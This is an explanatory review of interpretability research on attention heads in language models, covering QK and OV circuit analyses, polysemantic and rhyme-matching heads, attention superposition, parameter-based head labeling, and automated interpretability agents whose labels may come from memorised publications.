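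Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out a banana's colour first and then compare it with the stated colour, but they found no clear evidence of this. Some features that led to the answer differed between the prompts. A "plausible properties" feature was active for yellow, and a "discordant statements" feature was active for red. Both received strong input from the word "banana", but the input features there did not explain why the two prompts activated different features.

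The difference was in which heads carried the information. In one set, called concordance heads, pairing yellow with banana raised the attention score and pairing red with banana lowered it. In the other set, the discordance heads, the signs were reversed. The QK circuit therefore makes the comparison, and the OV circuit then writes that the statement is plausible or that something is wrong with it. Attention from a colour to "banana" means agreement in concordance heads and disagreement in discordance heads, although the heat maps could look the same.

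To test this, the researchers took the yellow prompt and changed only what these heads received on the query side, weakening a "yellow" feature and strengthening a "red" one. The concordance heads attended to "banana" less, the discordance heads attended to it more, and the model's answer changed to "No". Changing "No" to "Yes" required a stronger intervention. They suggest that several checks may have to succeed before the model accepts a statement, while a single failure may be enough for it to reject one. The same heads also seemed to distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", so "banana-colour heads" would be too narrow a label.

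This method explains a position's score, but a heat map shows its weight, which also depends on the scores of all competing positions. Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to identify which competitors mattered. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) work with the weight itself. They remove contributions from earlier components one at a time, recalculating the softmax after each removal, until the weight falls below a threshold. In GPT-2 small, the contributions that mattered on the Mary and John task depended strongly on the order of the names. This agrees with Kissane and colleagues' finding that the position signal depends on which side of "and" a name appears on.

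Both methods rely on directions that researchers found without deciding in advance what to look for. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead starts from a feature the researcher has chosen. It compares queries and keys that match on that feature with ones that don't, keeping everything else the same, and takes the difference. In an artificial task with known features, the method recovered the right number of dimensions as long as the head had enough dimensions for all the features. When it didn't, the features shared dimensions and the method could no longer separate them properly.

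### An induction head that matches rhymes

In HeadVis, ordinary induction explained only some of the attention of one head with a high induction score. In a text that contained "I'm" twice, the head attended from the second "I'm" to the token after the first, as an induction head would. But its strongest attention was from "gleam", which had not occurred before, to the line break after "dream".

In the feature breakdown, the match came from a query-side feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key-side feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head differs from a literal induction head only in its QK circuit, since it still copies the token it attends to, in this case a line break. Luger and colleagues therefore describe it as doing induction on sounds, because it predicts a line break after a word that rhymes with an earlier line ending.

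They also found heads that match a word with its translation, its opposite, or a related family term ("aunt" with "uncle"), and heads that match the first item of one list with the first item of another. These inexact matches were more common in the middle layers, while early induction heads often copied literally. The induction score counts only exact repeats, so it can miss heads that make inexact matches.

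### A head with three unrelated behaviours

Earlier research at Anthropic had found an early-layer head that helps Haiku track the length of a line of text. It attends from one line break to the previous one and, with help from heads that count characters, computes the line's width. On a broader range of text, Luger and colleagues saw it also attend between the pieces of years and long words. Haiku's tokenizer splits the years 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so "1776" becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". In "interpretability", for example, it attends from "ability" to "interpret".

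The three behaviours might have been one, since different tokens can produce similar queries and keys. The PCA plots made that unlikely, because the three kinds of token pair formed separate clusters in the queries, keys and outputs. PCA can mislead, because directions with high variance need not affect the attention score, and Luger and colleagues treat it as a source of hypotheses. But few of the texts they looked at showed any other behaviour, and they are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, meaning that it does several unrelated things. A stricter test, which they have not done, would be to build a separate head for each behaviour and check that the three together reproduce the original.

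The description of the year behaviour was still slightly wrong. The heat maps and the features both suggested that the behaviour covered 1000 to 1999, but when they tried every year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. They do not explain the cut-off. Even in one of their clearest cases, a description that fitted every example they had seen failed for 13 of the thousand years it was supposed to cover.

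### A head that finds the relevant item

Another head came from a multiple-choice question that asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. Kamath and colleagues found heads whose queries matched a "correct answer" feature at that option, and the match was stronger when the query also indicated that a multiple-choice answer was due. They tested the mechanism by weakening the feature at option B and adding it to a wrong option. On that evidence, "answer selection head" was a reasonable label for one of these heads.

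None of the texts where this head attends most strongly are multiple-choice questions. These questions are a small part of the dataset, so a head devoted to them would be surprising. The heat maps gave Luger and colleagues only a vague idea of what else the head does, and the PCA plots showed no separate clusters.

The features were more informative. In a sentiment classification and in a dialogue between two speakers, as in the multiple-choice question, the key side had a feature marking some content as relevant, and the query side had one indicating that the model was about to produce such content. The OV circuit always copied what the head attended to. But the features differed in each case, so it was unclear whether the head had one general behaviour or many similar ones.

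The researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that the matrix mapped to nearly the same direction. The closest ones also marked relevant content, but in contexts other than multiple-choice questions. These features were almost at right angles to one another before the key matrix was applied, so their similarity comes from the head itself. For the line-width head's behaviour on years, by contrast, the closest features were all about years.

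Luger and colleagues now describe the head as helping the model repeat earlier content by identifying what the model is about to mention. Their best guess is that this is a single behaviour, but they checked only a handful of examples and say the description is too loose to test on every text. A looser description is also harder to refute, so there is better support for changing the description than for claiming that a single one is enough. The decision heads in the persuasion experiments may be similar.

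### A head that attends to the odd one out

The fourth head attends mostly between names of places, people and teams, but it does not consistently link the names that are most closely related. It attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. In sentences that Luger and colleagues wrote themselves, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, and not to Modrić, who did.

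They then tested the head on 185 sentences, each of which lists five cities and says that all of them are in a certain country, although one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The head's matrices explain this result. Before the QK circuit, the vectors for a country and its own cities are somewhat similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After it, the similarity between the country's query and its own cities' keys is −0.47, while the similarity between its query and foreign cities' keys is about 0.01. The head therefore reverses the relationship, which lowers the attention between things that belong together. They call this same-set suppression. The name describes the effect on attention, and the evidence for it doesn't show whether the head makes a word more or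 less likely.

In ordinary text the pattern was much less clear. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87. The feature breakdown showed a Zambia feature at that "a", which an earlier head had put there after attending from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the weight to 0.08, and replacing it with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, lowered it to 0.10.

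So same-set suppression also operates here, but it is only part of the explanation. With the names of 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27, far below the 0.87 for Ivory Coast, even though none of those countries is Zambia. Some of the head's other examples have no odd one out, and some do not involve places. Luger and colleagues think they have found one mechanism in a head whose full behaviour they do not understand. Nobody could have found this mechanism from the heat map alone, because the map labels the position "a" and gives no sign of Zambia.

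### One function spread over several heads

All four studies describe single heads. That may be the wrong unit if a model spreads one function over several heads, none of which shows it clearly. This is called attention superposition. For example, two heads might move information from word B to word A by both attending from A to B, while each also attends to some unrelated word. What they write from the unrelated words might cancel. Each head's heat map would then look confusing, and only the sum of the two outputs would make sense.

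Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Progress on Attention*, looked for signs of this in an 18-layer language model. They trained a network with 100,000 features to imitate one of the model's layers. Each feature could move information through any weighted combination of the layer's attention patterns. In a second version, each feature could use only one head. To reach the same accuracy, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and its features more often attended between words with no apparent connection.

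A sparse autoencoder trained on heads from layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two autoencoders trained on the layers separately. Jermyn and colleagues considered the results significant evidence of superposition, but asked readers to treat them like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting.

The results are good evidence that functions are spread over heads, but weaker evidence that single heads are unreadable, because redundancy could produce similar results. GPT-2 has three name movers (the heads that copy the right name in the Mary and John sentences), and a description limited to one head per feature would need three features for what they do together, even though each head is easy to interpret on its own. The two layers in the second comparison also had the clearest induction heads, so they may have contained similar heads.

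In 2026, Luger and colleagues still had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model. They add that a head with several behaviours is not proof of it. A head can write in many directions, so later layers can distinguish its behaviours without using any other head, whereas a neuron writes in only one direction, so distinguishing two meanings of the same neuron requires other neurons.

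### Labels read from the parameters

Examining a head on more text reduces the risk of missing a behaviour, but no sample covers everything. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, avoid the problem by not running the model at all. Their method, MAPS, applies to every head much the same calculation that McDougall and colleagues used for L10H7's OV circuit,

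$$M = E\, W_{VO}\, U$$

where $E$ holds the vectors for the input tokens, $W_{VO}$ is the product of the value and output matrices, and $U$ converts vectors to logits. The row for "France" shows what the head would promote if it attended to "France". To find out whether a head maps countries to capitals, they count how often the capital is among the ten highest entries in the country's row (the top 25 for Llama models). If this happens for at least 15% of the pairs, they say that the head implements the relation. They also reverse the signs to find heads that lower the capital's logit.

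They tested 20 relations in six models. In Pythia 12B, removing the 75 heads with the highest country-to-capital scores cut accuracy on capitals from 97% to 0%, while removing random heads left it at 95%. Accuracy on control tasks did not fall. For turning adjectives into comparatives, removing 150 heads cut accuracy from 91% to 20%, but accuracy on control tasks also dropped, from 92% to 63%. Effects in the Llama models were often smaller. In the 70-billion-parameter version, removing 154 heads associated with pronouns did not change accuracy on the pronoun task.

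In GPT-2 small, MAPS classified all three name movers as name copiers, and L10H7 and L11H10 as heads that suppress names. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Wang and colleagues had used nearly the same calculation for their copy score. More usefully, MAPS found 21 other heads that copy names. Six are known backup heads, and the rest had no role in the published circuit. Elhelo and Geva tested one of them, L8H11. It promoted the name in 23% of cases when given "This is a document about" and a name, and in 92% after two examples of names copied with an arrow between them. So the head can copy names, but whether it does depends on where it attends, which MAPS can't show because it leaves out the QK circuit.

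They also found that each of the five heads that move or suppress names implements many other relations. That fits the HeadVis results, but the 15% threshold is low, and a head can pass it for several relations without having a separate mechanism for each. Related words often have similar vectors, so a head that copies "France" might also raise "French" and score on the relation between countries and languages. McDougall and colleagues saw something like this when L10H7 suppressed related forms of a word. MAPS can show that a head's matrices would promote a word, but only running the model on text can show whether the head ever does so.

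### Letting a language model write the labels

Elhelo and Geva also used GPT-4o to label heads without a list of relations. For each head, they gave GPT-4o the 30 tokens that the head's matrices amplify most, with the five tokens each one maps to. GPT-4o reported a pattern in 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. For example, one head maps weeks to months, months to years and years to decades. Five graduate students checked a sample of 272 heads, and their judgments of whether there was a pattern matched GPT-4o's in 80% of cases. Most of GPT-4o's errors were descriptions of patterns that weren't there.

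Others have automated different parts of this work. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe the signals that make heads attend, then tested whether a second model accepted each description more often for texts where the signal was strong than for random texts. By this standard, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, but only 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B. They say the test is meant to separate signal from noise, so passing it doesn't show that a description is accurate. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) applies a similar procedure to directions in a head's matrices and finds that one head can have several interpretations. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* labels heads with programs instead, and models did better with heads replaced by their programs than with those heads removed.

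An automated system that reproduces published labels may be recalling them rather than finding them by experiment. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* compared published labels with those from a system built on Claude Opus 4.1 that designs and runs its own experiments on heads. On six published circuits, the system's labels looked competitive with the experts'. But Claude could also list the heads of GPT-2's Mary and John circuit without experiments or web access. It correctly gave all three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads, though its printed list leaves out L10H7. GPT-5, the judge, recited an account that includes L10H7. The table compares it with the published roles.

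| Head | GPT-5 from memory | Published role |
|---|---|---|
| L9H6, L9H9 | Copy the right name | Same |
| L10H7 | Attends to the repeated name and lowers its logit | Attends mostly to the right name and lowers its logit |
| L7H9 | Lowers the repeated name's logit | Steers the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
| L7H6 | Same as L7H9 | Not one of the S-inhibition heads |
| L0H1, L0H10 | Attend to nearby earlier tokens | Detect a repeated token |

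The mistaken account of L10H7 as a "subject suppressor" came from this recitation. GPT-5 also gives the head its published name, "negative name mover", so anyone who checked only the name would mark the answer correct.

The system relied on its experimental results as well as memory. When the researchers mixed randomly rearranged data into those results, its accuracy on this circuit fell sharply once the random share passed 70%. Below that level accuracy hardly changed, which could mean that Claude recognised the circuit or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

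*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* therefore proposes a test that does not depend on published labels. If two heads have the same function, swapping their QK matrices or their OV matrices should barely change the model's predictions. In GPT-2, the other name movers were closer to L10H0 by this measure than heads with different roles were. The test can check whether heads belong together, but not whether the description of the group is right.

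Published labels can be wrong too. Head L2H6 of Pythia-160M had been labeled a previous-token head in earlier research, based on the Mary and John task, but Claude's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. The researchers then ran the head on 150 pieces of ordinary text, and it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.
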